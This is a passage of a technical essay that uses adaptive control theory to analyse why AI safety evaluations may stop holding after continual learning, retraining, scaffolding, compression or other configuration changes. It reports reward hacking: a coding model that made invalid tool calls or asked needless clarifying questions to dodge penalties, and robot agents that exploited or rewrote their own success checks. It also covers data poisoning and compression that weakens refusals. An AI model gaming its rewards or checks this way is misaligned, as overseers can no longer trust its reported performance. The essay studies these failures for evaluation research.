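Anderson distinguishes three time scales. The feedback loop should be the fastest, with the plant responding to a command in perhaps a few seconds. Identification, which updates the estimates or gains, should be slower. The plant's own variation, such as a delivery truck getting lighter over a day, should be the slowest. If the plant varies faster than identification can follow, the controller is always tuned to the plant's past behavior. If identification is as fast as the loop, the controller changes its gains before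 the last change has taken full effect.

### A larger command breaks a working controller

The MIT rule, the gradient scheme from 1958, can fail because it adapts too fast. Suppose the designer knows everything about a plant except its overall gain $k_p$:

$$\ddot y + a\dot y + by = k_p u.$$

The reference model is the same equation with a known gain $k_m$ and input $r$. The controller commands $u = \theta r$, so the right value of $\theta$ is $k_m/k_p$. The MIT rule moves $\theta$ in whatever direction reduces the squared error, where $e = y - y_m$:

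$$\dot\theta \propto -e\,\frac{\partial e}{\partial\theta}.$$

If the command stays at a constant $R$, raising $\theta$ by one unit raises the plant's settled output by $k_pR/b$. The designer doesn't know $k_p$, so they use $k_m$ in its place and absorb the constant $b$ into the adaptation speed $g$. The rule becomes $\dot\theta = -g\,k_m R\,e$.

After the model has settled, the error obeys $\ddot e + a\dot e + be = (k_p\theta - k_m)R$. Differentiating this and substituting the rule gives

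$$\dddot e + a\ddot e + b\dot e + g\,k_m k_p R^2\,e = 0.$$

By the Routh–Hurwitz test, the loop is unstable when $g\,k_mk_pR^2$ exceeds $ab$. If $a = 3$, $b = 2$, $g = 2$ and $k_mk_p = 1$, the limit is 6. At $R = 1$, $g\,k_mk_pR^2$ is 2, and the error oscillates with an amplitude that halves about every three seconds. At $R = 2$, it is 8, and the amplitude doubles about every eight seconds.

The plant and the adaptation setting are the same in both cases. The command appears squared because the controller multiplies it by $\theta$ and the adaptive law multiplies it by the error. Doubling the command therefore makes adaptation four times as fast. An engineer could test this controller at $R = 1$ for a year without learning that it fails above $R = 1.73$.

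Annaswamy and Fradkov note that the MIT rule is especially prone to instability when there is enough phase lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameters. The example supports this, because if the plant had only one lag, $\dot y + by = k_pu$, the error equation would be second-order with positive coefficients, and the loop would be stable at every $R$.

One remedy is to divide the update by $1+R^2$. The quantity that has to stay below 6 is then $2R^2/(1+R^2)$, which is always less than 2. But if the plant's gain were more than three times as large, a big enough command could make the loop unstable again.

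### When averaging is safe to use

Engineers rarely solve the full equations of an adaptive system. They usually use averaging: they treat the slowly changing parameters as constant while the fast signals settle, calculate the average rate at which those signals change the parameters, and then use only that average rate to predict how the parameters move. The estimate that the gain in the Rohrs experiment drifted at about $A^2/4$ per second came from this kind of calculation.

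For the MIT rule, holding $\theta$ still lets the error settle at $(k_p\theta - k_m)R/b$. Putting this into the rule gives

$$\dot\theta = -\frac{g\,k_mR^2}{b}\,(k_p\theta - k_m).$$

According to this equation, $\theta$ approaches the right value smoothly at every $R$, at a rate of $R^2$ per second in the example. At $R = 0.1$ it predicts a rate of 0.0100 per second, very close to the true rate of 0.0102. At $R = 1$ it predicts 1 per second, but the real error oscillates and dies out at only 0.24 per second. At $R = 2$ it still predicts fast, smooth convergence, but the real loop is unstable.

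The plant's slowest response decays at a rate of 1 per second, so averaging works while $R^2$ is well below 1. Outside that range, the averaged equation gives a reassuring but wrong answer, and nothing in the equation reveals the error.

### Every snapshot stable, the system unstable

Another way to check a changing system is to stop it at many moments and ask each time whether it would be stable if it never changed again. Control engineers call this frozen-time analysis. A system can pass at every instant and still grow without limit, as in this well-known example by Markus and Yamabe:

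$$\dot x = A(t)\,x, \qquad A(t) = \begin{bmatrix} -1+1.5\cos^2 t & 1-1.5\sin t\cos t \\ -1-1.5\sin t\cos t & -1+1.5\sin^2 t \end{bmatrix}.$$

At every $t$ the diagonal entries add up to $-0.5$ and the determinant is 0.5, so the eigenvalues are always $-0.25 \pm 0.66i$. The negative real part means that each frozen copy describes an oscillation that dies out. Yet substitution confirms that

$$x(t) = e^{t/2}\begin{bmatrix}\cos t\\ -\sin t\end{bmatrix}$$

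is a solution, and it grows 148-fold in ten seconds.

Josić and Rosenbaum give a geometric explanation in *Unstable Solutions of Non-Autonomous Linear Differential Equations*. A stable system can push the state away from equilibrium before bringing it back. In this example, a frozen copy can enlarge a deviation by about 60% before shrinking it. The system pushes the state outward only when the state lies in certain directions from equilibrium. In a frozen copy, the state would soon turn out of those directions. But $A(t)$ rotates them at one radian per second, exactly as fast as this solution turns, so the state never leaves them.

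Josić and Rosenbaum's theorem, applied to this matrix, shows that the system is unstable only if a full clockwise turn takes between about 3.7 and 21 seconds. It is stable if the rotation is slower, and also if it is faster, because fast rotation averages out the outward pushes.

Frozen tests can also make a stable system look unstable. Josić and Rosenbaum describe an example by Wu in which every frozen copy is unstable, with eigenvalues of $-13$ and 2, but the changing system is stable.

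### How slow is slow enough

If each frozen copy is stable, slow enough variation makes the whole system stable. Desoer (1969), in *Slowly varying system ẋ = A(t)x*, gave explicit bounds for this result, which Rosenbrock had proved earlier. Gao, Liberzon and colleagues (2018), in *Unified stability criteria for slowly time-varying and switched linear systems*, state it as follows. Suppose the entries of $A$ stay bounded, the real parts of its eigenvalues stay below some fixed negative number, and every frozen copy satisfies

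$$\|e^{A(t)s}\| \le c\,e^{-\lambda s} \quad\text{for all } s \ge 0.$$

Here $c$ limits how much a deviation can grow before it shrinks, and $\lambda$ is how fast it eventually shrinks. The changing system is then stable if

$$\|\dot A(t)\| \le \frac{4\lambda^2}{3c^4}.$$

In the Markus–Yamabe example, $c$ is about 2.6 and $\lambda$ about 0.25. The bound guarantees stability only if each turn takes at least an hour and a half, whereas the true limit is 21 seconds. The guarantee is correct but roughly 250 times stricter than necessary. Engineers often accept this strictness because they can apply the condition without fully solving the equations. A later version of the theorem, by Ioannou and Sun, limits the average rate of change instead of the rate at each instant, so the system can change quickly for a short time if it then slows down.

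Some systems jump between settings instead of changing gradually. For these, engineers set a dwell time, a minimum wait between one switch and the next. *Stabilizing switching signals* (2013) explains the idea in terms of energy. A switch can add energy, and the stable system that follows needs enough time to dissipate it. With the constants above, each switch can multiply a deviation by at most $c$, and waiting for a time $\tau$ shrinks it by $e^{-\lambda\tau}$. The deviation therefore shrinks over each full cycle if

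$$\tau > \frac{\ln c}{\lambda},$$

which is about 3.9 seconds for jumps between rotated copies of the Markus–Yamabe matrix.

Hespanha and Morse's *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* proved that switching needs to be slow only on average. Tanwani's *ISS of Switched Systems under Dwell-Time Conditions* (2022) states this condition as an upper limit of $N_0 + (t-s)/\tau_a$ on the number of switches between times $s$ and $t$. The constant $N_0$ allows a few switches in quick succession, and $\tau_a$ is the average time between switches. Gao and colleagues showed that the total of all gradual changes and jumps can serve as a single measure for both systems that change gradually and systems that jump. Liu's *Unified stability criteria for perturbed LTV systems with unstable instantaneous dynamics* (2021) extended this to systems that are briefly unstable, provided they don't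 spend too much time unstable.

All these results assume that something carries over from one setting to the next, as the car's speed does when its controller changes gains. A frozen language model without memory carries nothing from one conversation to another, so testing each version can show how that version behaves. Once agents keep notes, or developers train on data that earlier versions helped produce, the history also matters, and testing each version from a clean start would leave out part of the system. Proposed waiting periods between models would impose something like a dwell time, but no one has measured the $c$ or $\lambda$ needed to calculate its length.

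### The argument that evaluations have a half-life

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) applies this concern to continual learning. It argues that if a model learned from its users, its weights after six months would differ from the ones that were tested, even though no one had released a new version, so the evaluation would become less reliable over time.

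The post describes a coding assistant that refuses to write malware when testers ask. Some users push back on refusals by saying they are security professionals, and many are telling the truth. A model that learns from user satisfaction could learn that people who push back are usually legitimate, and its threshold for refusing would gradually shift without any attack. The same assistant could learn about exploits from legitimate discussions with security researchers, and an earlier test of its abilities would then be out of date.

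The argument that safety guarantees expire is convincing, but the argument that they have a half-life is weaker. Radioactive atoms have a half-life because each has the same chance of decaying in any given second. The effects of updates to a language model are far less uniform, since the same kind of benign fine-tuning can remove most of one model's refusals and almost none of another's. The number and content of the updates would probably be a better predictor than elapsed time of how much value an evaluation has lost.

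The post also warns that testing a learning model continuously could teach it to pass the tests. Evaluators can avoid this by copying the weights and testing the copy with learning switched off. The copy stays fixed, but testing it doesn't show what the original will learn later. To study that, they could let several copies learn from different samples of user data and measure how much their behavior diverges. The results would still depend on whether the samples resembled later use, and an attacker could make sure they didn't. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) warns that someone could plant data to steer a fast-learning model toward false or harmful beliefs.

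### How far continual learning has reached deployed models

The Oxford post said in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not arrived for frontier models and was probably some way off. S&P Global (2026) reported in February that most deployed generative AI systems did not update their weights while answering users. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that when Claude appears to remember a user, it is reading notes from a separate database. In late November, Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, still described language models as normally trained and then frozen, but thought a paper by Fan and colleagues could prove a turning point. Fan and colleagues gave a model a broken version of itself to repair, which is a much narrower task than learning safely from millions of customers.

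Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* defines continual learning more broadly, to include lasting changes to an agent's memory or instructions. By that definition, agents that store lessons from past work already learn continually.

Losing certification is one reason for developers to hold back from continual learning in deployment. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that this loss, not computing time, is the main drawback. A released model accumulates benchmark reports, red-team reviews and integration tests, all of which refer to one exact set of weights.

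### A model retrained every few hours

Composer, a coding model made by the software company Cursor, may be the nearest thing to continual learning in a widely used product. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a process that can produce a new version as often as every five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026.

In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. It then evaluates the new version and deploys it if there are no significant regressions. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Each release is fixed and could be tested, because the model doesn't learn during a conversation. But at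 full speed, Cursor would replace the model 33 times during a one-week outside assessment.

Composer's behavior also affected the data that Cursor used to train it. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those examples never received a negative reward. Suppose success earns $+1$, failure earns $-1$ and a discarded example counts as 0. If the chance of failing is $p$, a valid attempt has an average reward of $1-2p$, so an invalid call gives a higher reward once $p$ exceeds one half. The failures would then disappear from the training data, making the model look better than it was. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

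In another case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. The model learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was never penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues say the editing rate would have fallen steeply if left unchecked. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make this kind of cheating harder to get away with than a simulation does, and that each attempt in effect becomes a bug report. That seems right for failures that annoy users or affect a metric someone monitors. But relying on real users would not have helped with the GPT-4o update, where their approval was part of the problem. The paper describes evaluations for regressions in the product but does not mention safety tests. Its examples show that a model can exploit such a feedback loop and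 that engineers can sometimes catch it, but two cases from one company can't establish how often either happens.

### Why late feedback calls for slower updates

Feedback now usually arrives within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks, so users may give feedback only every few hours or less often. Feedback that takes longer than a release cycle describes a version no longer in use, much as lag in the plant makes the MIT rule react to an old setting.

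A simple model shows how this could cause trouble. Let $x_n$ be the amount by which release $n$ asks too many clarifying questions, and suppose that each new release tries to remove a share $K$ of the excess measured $d$ releases earlier:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n - K\,x_{n-d}.$$

The excess dies out only if

$$0 < K < 2\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{4d+2}\right).$$

With fresh feedback ($d = 0$), the upper limit is 2, so removing half the excess each time works well. With releases every five hours and feedback that is a day old, $d$ is about 5 and the limit drops to 0.28. The same correction would then make the model swing between too many questions and too few, by growing amounts. Releasing once a day would reduce $d$ to 1 and raise the limit to 1, making the correction safe again. These numbers are only illustrative, because real training is noisier and less linear. Still, a developer whose feedback is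 getting slower has a reason to make smaller changes or release less often, even if each release passes its tests.

### How long a safety margin lasts

A margin can run out even when every deployed model is frozen, because developers keep making more capable ones. Suppose an assessment finds a capability a factor $m$ below the level at which stronger safeguards become necessary, and the capability doubles every $T$ months. The margin then lasts

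$$t = T\log_2 m.$$

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently AI models choose experiments in AI research, comparing them with the best human expert on each of eight tasks. A score of 2 means the model reached the same result as the expert with half the computing time. The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025. Growth at that rate would use up a margin of 1.5 in 1.75 months, or about 53 days. If an assessment takes six weeks, its result would be out of date 11 days after it is finished.

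| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | A margin of 1.5 lasts | Left after a six-week assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 months | Fast end of the 95% interval | 30 days | None (12 days too late) |
| 3.0 months | Central estimate | 53 days | 11 days |
| 5.0 months | Slow end of the interval | 89 days | 47 days |
| 14.6 months | Final scores, ignoring computing time | 260 days | 218 days |

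The choice of measure matters most. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much of the computing budget they used, and found a doubling time of 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The two measures can differ this much if late improvements come slowly and use a lot of computing time, because a slightly better researcher then saves much of that time. The efficiency measure is probably the better one for judging how quickly AI could speed up research, while the final score is more relevant to whether a model can reach a dangerous result at all.

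The calculation also assumes that the trend continues. Jaffe and Sherburn found that efficiency had doubled only every 14 months before December 2025. An assessor using that rate in November 2025 would have expected a margin of 1.5 to last about 249 days, but the pace more than quadrupled soon afterwards. Progress comes in jumps when developers finish new models, so a margin may stay the same for weeks and then disappear in a day.

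Even the starting margin is uncertain. The best model in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The upper end is 1.9 times the estimate, so a margin of 1.5 based on that estimate might already be gone when testers report it. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's score. Their tasks also had clear scoring and ran on a single processor. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, though they found no evidence that this would change the doubling time.

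The 53 days apply to a claim about whatever model a developer has most recently trained, including models it uses internally. A single frozen model doesn't get better at research when its successors do, so the 53 days don't apply to it. For a claim about its latest model to hold for three months after a six-week assessment, a developer would need a starting margin of about 2.7 at the central rate.

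## Results from one configuration applied to another

A frozen model's weights stay the same even as its developer trains successors, but its test results also depend on its configuration, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and safeguards around it. Results from one configuration may therefore not apply to another. Control engineers had a similar problem when they tried to improve controllers in stages. They ran the plant under one controller, fitted a model to the data, used that model to design a better controller, installed it and started again. This can fail because the fitted model may not hold under the next controller, as Anderson warned and the Rohrs example showed.

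### Two plants that look alike at low gain

Anderson's example is a pair of plants that differ by one short lag:

$$P_1 = \frac{1}{s+1}, \qquad P_2 = \frac{1}{(s+1)(0.1s+1)}.$$

The controller commands $u = k(r-y)$, and the reference $r$ is raised from 0 to 1. With gain $k=1$, both outputs climb to 0.5 without overshoot and never differ by more than 0.063. An engineer with slightly noisy data could reasonably choose $P_1$, the simpler model.

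For $P_1$, more gain only makes the loop faster, so a redesign might raise $k$ to 100. If the real plant is $P_2$, the closed loop then obeys $s^2 + 11s + 1010 = 0$. Its damping ratio is $\zeta = 11/(2\sqrt{1010}) = 0.17$, and the output overshoots by

$$e^{-\pi\zeta/\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}} \approx 58\%.$$

The new data reveal the missing lag, and the engineer can switch to $P_2$. But the real plant may have a third lag of 0.01 seconds, which made almost no difference at low gain. The closed loop is then

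$$0.001s^3 + 0.111s^2 + 1.11s + (1+k) = 0,$$

and the Routh–Hurwitz test puts the stability limit at a gain of about 122. $P_2$ has no such limit, since it is stable at every positive gain. Each redesign can move the loop to a gain where another omitted lag matters.

### How far a controller can safely move

One remedy is to keep each change small, which requires a suitable measure of size. Control engineers use the gap metric. In Vinnicombe's version, the distance between two controllers $C_0$ and $C_1$ is the largest value, over all frequencies, of

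$$\frac{|C_0 - C_1|}{\sqrt{1+|C_0|^2}\,\sqrt{1+|C_1|^2}},$$

provided the pair meets a technical condition, as all the examples here do. The distance lies between 0 and 1, and the same formula works for two plants. A stable loop also has a margin, the smallest value over all frequencies of

$$\frac{|1+PC|}{\sqrt{1+|P|^2}\,\sqrt{1+|C|^2}}.$$

If someone replaces the plant or the controller with another at a distance smaller than this margin, the loop stays stable.

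Whether two plants are close enough for the theorem's guarantee to hold depends on the controller. Anderson's two plants are 0.085 apart. With a gain of $k \ge 1$, the margin of $P_1$ is $1/\sqrt{1+k^2}$, which is 0.71 at a gain of 1 and 0.01 at a gain of 100. The theorem therefore guarantees that the controller with a gain of 1 also works on $P_2$, but it guarantees nothing about the controller with a gain of 100.

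The theorem also covers only limited changes to the controller. With all three lags, the real loop has a margin of 0.66 at a gain of 1. The theorem covers raising the gain to 10, which is a change of 0.63, but not to 100, which is a change of 0.70 and exceeds the margin. The guarantee ends at a gain of about 17, well below the true limit of 122, so the engineer has to raise the gain in steps, measuring the margin again after each step to calculate the next.

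The margin has to describe the real loop. An engineer who calculated it from $P_1$ would get 0.71. The distance from a gain of 1 to any higher gain is less than that, so any increase would appear safe. In practice, engineers measure the closed loop or subtract an allowance for model errors.

### Widening the range in steps

In *Iterative Adaptive Control*, Kosut (2001) traces a related method to a conversation with Anderson about learning to windsurf. A beginner controls the board gently at first and learns from falls how to react faster. The engineering version starts with a cautious controller and gradually increases the bandwidth, the range of frequencies over which the controller tries to make the plant follow commands. Lee, Anderson and colleagues developed the idea into a design procedure in *A new approach to adaptive robust control* and reported encouraging simulations.

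*The Windsurfer Approach to Iterative Control and Identification Using an H∞ Algorithm*, by Dehghani, Lanzon and Anderson, describes a later version that increases the bandwidth by 10% at a time. Before each increase, the algorithm checks whether the design meets its performance limits and whether the model still predicts how the real loop behaves. If either check fails, the engineer returns to the previous controller and identifies the plant again. The procedure ends when a newly identified model still doesn't allow another increase.

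Dehghani and colleagues simulated a robot arm with several resonances, starting at a bandwidth of 0.1 radians per second. Their algorithm needed a new model at 1.0 and again at 8.2, and it stopped at 11.2. An earlier windsurfing design had reached 12 on the same arm, about 7% higher, but its largest mismatch between the predicted and real loops was 2.15, about eight times the new design's 0.26.

The stop is a useful warning that the engineer can't reach the original goal safely with this method, but some other controller might still reach it. Kosut explains that repeated identification and redesign may miss the best controller even with unlimited data, because each new model is fitted to data collected under the previous controller.

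### The same model inside different software

A scaffold is the software that organizes a language model's work, for example by splitting up a task or giving the model tools. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models directly and in three scaffolds, with 60,112 scored evaluations of bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and unnecessary refusals.

Two of the scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than a point. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. It split each question among several calls to the model and usually left out the multiple-choice options, so these calls had to answer open-ended questions. A final call received the options and used these answers to choose one.

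Some of the 7.3 points may therefore come from changing the question. In a separate comparison, removing the answer options raised the safety score by 4.8 points on the bias benchmark and 19.6 on the sycophancy benchmark, and lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 9.2. Gringras also scored the two formats by different methods, so these gaps don't show that a model became safer or less knowledgeable. Anyone comparing scores across configurations has to keep both the question format and the scoring method the same.

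The averages also hide opposite effects on different models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. As with fine-tuning, no standard correction works for every model. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6 and asks for an independent replication, but the overall map-reduce result held without that model in the analysis.

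Gringras also cites research in which system prompts shaped agents' behavior as much as the choice of model did. Memory and tools can matter too, as with the agents that became less safe as they accumulated memories. A new scaffold may also bring out abilities that earlier testers missed, so a low capability score carries over no more reliably than a good safety score.

### Compression that changes refusals

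Developers compress parts of a system to make it cheaper or faster, and they may regard this as purely technical. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) examined a method in which an encoder shortens the input before the model processes it. Llama 3.1 8B refused 96% of harmful prompts without compression and 37% with it. For Llama 2 7B, with a different compression method, refusals fell only from 97% to 86%. Refusals of safe prompts stayed near zero, so ordinary users would not have noticed a difference.

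Another method compresses the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for text the model has already processed. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) stored the cache using fewer bits per number and repeated the same 320 harmful prompts from HarmBench.

| Model and bits per number | Refused before | Refused after | Earlier refusals that became compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
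| Gemma 2 9B, 3 bits | 72.8% | 71.6% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 3 bits | 65.3% | 76.6% | 12.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, 4 bits | 37.5% | 38.4% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B, 3 bits | 51.9% | 32.8% | 56.6% |

The compressed Llama model complied with about 25 of the 209 prompts it had refused before compression, and refused about 61 others that it had previously answered. It therefore looks safer on average, and a developer would find those 25 only by comparing the answers prompt by prompt.

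Testing a few compression levels doesn't show what happens between them. Llama's refusal rate rose from 65.0% at 4 bits to 76.6% at 3 bits, then fell to 34.7% at 2 bits. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which compressing the weights also had irregular effects, sometimes weakening refusals and sometimes strengthening them.

### A robot's safety limit in the wrong units

Many robot models don't output movements in physical units. They output a normalized number $z$, usually between −1 and 1, and separate software converts it into a movement $a$:

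$$a = q_{01} + \frac{z+1}{2}\,(q_{99} - q_{01}).$$

Here $q_{01}$ and $q_{99}$ are the 1st and 99th percentiles of the movements in a reference dataset. Suppose these are −0.04 and 0.04 radians for one joint, and a safety check blocks any output above $z = 0.5$. The check limits each movement to 0.02 radians. If an engineer adds data from a task with larger movements and the percentiles become −0.10 and 0.10, the same check allows 0.05 radians, even though its code hasn't changed.

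Hong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FAN*, showed that such changes matter on a real two-armed robot. They trained a model on sequences of five tasks and compared ways of choosing the percentiles. When they recalculated the percentiles after every task, the average final score was 59.0 out of 100, and scores on earlier tasks fell by 22.7 points. When they set them once, from eight calibration movements, the final score was 95.3 and scores on earlier tasks fell by almost nothing. These results concern performance, but Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, drew the safety conclusion that someone would have to recheck a limit stated in the old coordinates.

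Hong and colleagues also fine-tuned the weights for each task, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the conversion. *Same Weights, Different Robot* (Tai, 2026) isolates it by replaying recorded demonstrations in simulation, keeping the normalized actions fixed but swapping in percentiles from a related dataset. Success on one group of tasks fell from 28 out of 28 to 2 out of 28, and moving only partway toward the wrong percentiles caused smaller drops. A robot that gets feedback on its progress might correct some of these errors, but a replay can't. A safety review that checked only the model's weights would have missed the cause.

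This kind of mismatch is easy to catch in advance, because the formula gives the change in every movement without running the model or the robot. Stating the limit in radians instead of normalized units would have avoided the problem in the example.

### Tuning a configuration to pass a test

Developers often try many prompts or scaffolds and keep the one that scores best. Suppose 20 configurations all fail 5% of the time, and a developer tests each on 200 prompts. If their results vary independently, the best-scoring one will show a failure rate of about 2.4% on average. Because all 20 are equally safe, the apparent improvement comes from picking the luckiest result.

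A new set of prompts corrects this error, but it doesn't help if the developer has tuned the system to exploit the judge's scoring mistakes, because the same judge will repeat them on the new prompts. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in systems that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, where optimization can favor actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. They conclude that an evaluator's value as evidence depends on how independent it is of the system under test.

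Luo and colleagues collect several examples from robotics. In PlayWorld, which trains robots inside a learned simulation, long training could keep raising the simulated reward while success on the real robot fell. In another case, an agent learned new skills over 123 simulated rounds. Its changes kept passing their tests, but it never completed the target task, partly because it was optimizing for the evaluator's errors. In a third case, an agent saved its own program for recognizing success. The program counted 699 later attempts as successful, but 91% of them had actually failed.

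Developers can still use a tuning test to find and fix problems. But a safety claim requires a test that wasn't used to choose the configuration, preferably with a judge that makes different mistakes from the tuning test's judge.

### What a new configuration can inherit

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) ties every claim about a robot to a particular configuration, set of tasks and environment, and warns against assuming that evidence stays valid after a material change. Laws have their own definitions of a modification, but engineers need to work out which parts of the old evidence depended on what changed. This requires a record of the whole tested configuration, including compression settings and conversion rules. Luo and colleagues give the example of a robot with a new gripper. Its old force limit may no longer be valid, but its strategy of letting go, backing away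 and trying again may still work.

The strongest case for keeping an old result is a proof that the new configuration behaves identically. *The Robot Is Not Its Description* (2026) gives one for changes such as moving the zero point of a joint's angle. If software exactly converts every input to the old coordinates and every action back, the robot follows the same physical path. The proof is that the policy receives the same first input, so it takes the same first action, which leads to the same second input, and so on.

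A developer can sometimes show that a change can't affect a particular claim. If an agent has no permission to make payments, giving it a calculator doesn't change that. But the calculator's description becomes part of the prompt and could affect how the agent responds to harmful requests, so claims about its behavior still need testing.

Without either argument, the developer has to compare the two configurations on a sample. If $p$ is the probability that the old one fails, and $q$ is the probability that the old one succeeds but the new one fails, the new failure rate is at most $p+q$. Suppose the old configuration passed 3,000 trials without a failure, so that $p$ is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. If the new one then passes 300 trials, $q$ is below 1%, and the sum is 1.1%. But the 300 trials alone would limit the new failure rate to 1%, so the old evidence doesn't improve the bound.

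Old test results are more useful when comparing the two configurations' answers takes much less work than judging them. Suppose the developer removes randomness from both configurations and runs them on 100,000 logged prompts. If software finds that 98,000 answers are identical, people need to judge only the other 2,000. If none of those is a new failure, the rate of new failures, $q$, is below 0.003%. The developer can then keep almost the whole original claim for the kinds of prompts in the log, provided the logged prompts resemble those in the original test.

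Logs are less useful for agents that take many steps. Once the new configuration acts differently, the rest of the log describes a situation that no longer exists. Kosut explains that old data can rule out a controller before anyone installs it, but a controller that passes this check still has no guarantee. The developer has to run the new agent, and can use the windsurfing approach by giving it few permissions at first and adding more only while its measured behavior matches predictions based on the old results.

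If the predictions fail, the developer can go back to the previous configuration. Luo and colleagues advise restoring all of its components together, since an old policy may not work with a newer memory format. Restoring the software won't repair a damaged gripper, so the developer has to set the limits on each trial before it starts.

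## Limiting updates so that a guarantee survives them

A developer who retests after every change learns what each change did only after making it. Adaptive control engineers also worked on restricting updates in advance so that the proof still holds after any of them. They had little choice, because a controller that retunes itself many times a second can't be reassessed each time.

### Four repairs to the adaptive law

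The drift example, with $\dot x = x + u + d$, $u = -kx$ and $\dot k = x^2$, is simple enough to test each repair on. Suppose the disturbance is a steady $d = 1$ and the loop starts from $x = 1$ and $k = 5$. The error $x$ stays near $1/(k-1)$, which is never zero, so $k$ keeps growing. After about 19 minutes, $k$ passes 16.2, the stability limit with the two actuator lags.

A dead zone tells the controller not to learn from errors that the disturbance could explain:

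$$\dot k = \begin{cases} x^2 & |x| > x_0 \\ 0 & |x| \le x_0. \end{cases}$$

If the disturbance never exceeds $D$, any gain above $1 + D/x_0$ eventually brings the error below the threshold $x_0$, and adaptation stops. With $D = 1$ and a threshold of 0.1, the gain stops at about 11. The designer has to know $D$, and an error of up to 0.1 remains. A stricter threshold isn't safer, because at 0.05 the gain would climb towards 21, well past the limit. In the original drift example, where the disturbance fades, a threshold of 0.1 would have stopped adaptation at a gain of 15.8, only slightly below the limit.

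Leakage, also called σ-modification, pulls the gain steadily back towards a reference value, here zero:

$$\dot k = x^2 - \sigma k.$$

To see why this keeps $k$ bounded, take $V = \tfrac12x^2 + \tfrac12(k-2)^2$ again. Its derivative is now

$$\dot V = -x^2 + xd - \sigma k(k-2) \;\le\; -\sigma V + \tfrac12 d^2 + 2\sigma$$

for any $\sigma \le 1$. Whenever $V$ exceeds $D^2/(2\sigma) + 2$, it must fall. With $\sigma = 0.01$ and $D = 1$, that level is 52, so the gain can never exceed $2 + \sqrt{104}$, or about 12.2. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe the general aim of such corrections in the same way: $V$ should decrease everywhere outside some bounded region.

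With the leak, the error no longer converges exactly to zero. Under the steady disturbance, the gain settles at 5.3 and the error at 0.23. Even without a disturbance, the loop can't stay at $x = 0$, because the leak would reduce the gain below 1 and the plant would become unstable. It settles instead at $k = 1$ with an error of $\sqrt\sigma = 0.1$.

The error can grow much larger before the system settles. Starting from $x = 1$ and $k = 5$ with no disturbance, the error vanishes within seconds, and the leak then drains the gain for about 160 seconds until it reaches 1. The error then starts to grow again, but from so close to zero that it stays very small for several more minutes. At around 500 seconds it rises sharply to about 0.97 before the gain recovers. A little noise would make this burst earlier and smaller, and later bursts are also smaller. *Bursting phenomena in continuous-time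 adaptive systems with a σ-modification* (Hsu and Costa, 1987) showed that leakage alone can cause bursting. For a simple plant with a periodic input, *Bifurcations and chaos in a periodically forced prototype adaptive control system* (Kuznetsov and Piccardi, 1994) found that leakage kept every trajectory bounded but that the motion could be chaotic.

Leaking towards a gain of 3 instead of zero would reduce this problem by letting the loop rest at $x = 0$, but the designer would have to know that 3 is a stabilizing gain, and the controller was supposed to find such a gain itself. Another version, e-modification, scales the leak by the size of the error, so the leak fades as the error does.

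Projection keeps the parameters inside a fixed set. For this plant, it could use $\dot k = x^2$ while $k < 12$ and $\dot k = 0$ once $k$ reaches 12. The Lyapunov argument still holds because projection only blocks movement away from the value 2 used in $V$. The designer must know in advance a set that contains a good value and no dangerous ones. Sometimes this set comes from physics. Serrani (2022), in *Lecture Notes on Nonlinear and Adaptive Control of Advanced Aerospace Systems*, assumes that an aircraft's uncertain aerodynamic coefficients lie in a known box and that each control surface keeps at least a known share of its effectiveness.

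Normalization divides the update by a measure of signal size, for example $\dot k = x^2/(1+x^2)$, so that the gain never moves faster than 1 per second. It solved the MIT rule's problem with large commands. It does almost nothing about drift, since at an error of 0.1 it slows adaptation by only 1%, and bursting occurred in Åström's example even though the estimator was normalized. Normalization is more useful when combined with projection. Radenkovic, Leininger and Lawrence (1993), in *Bursting Phenomena in the Adaptive Control of Time Varying Systems*, proved that the combination gives global stability without persistent excitation, provided the plant changes slowly enough.

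| Adaptive law | Error and gain with no disturbance | Error and gain with $d = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 and 5.1 | Gain grows without limit |
| Dead zone, $x_0 = 0.1$ | 0 and 5.1 | 0.10 and 11 |
| Leakage, $\sigma = 0.01$ | 0.10 and 1.0 | 0.23 and 5.3 |
| e-modification, $\sigma = 0.01$ | 0 and 5.1 | 0.11 and 10.5 |
| Projection at 12 | 0 and 5.1 | 0.09 and 12 |
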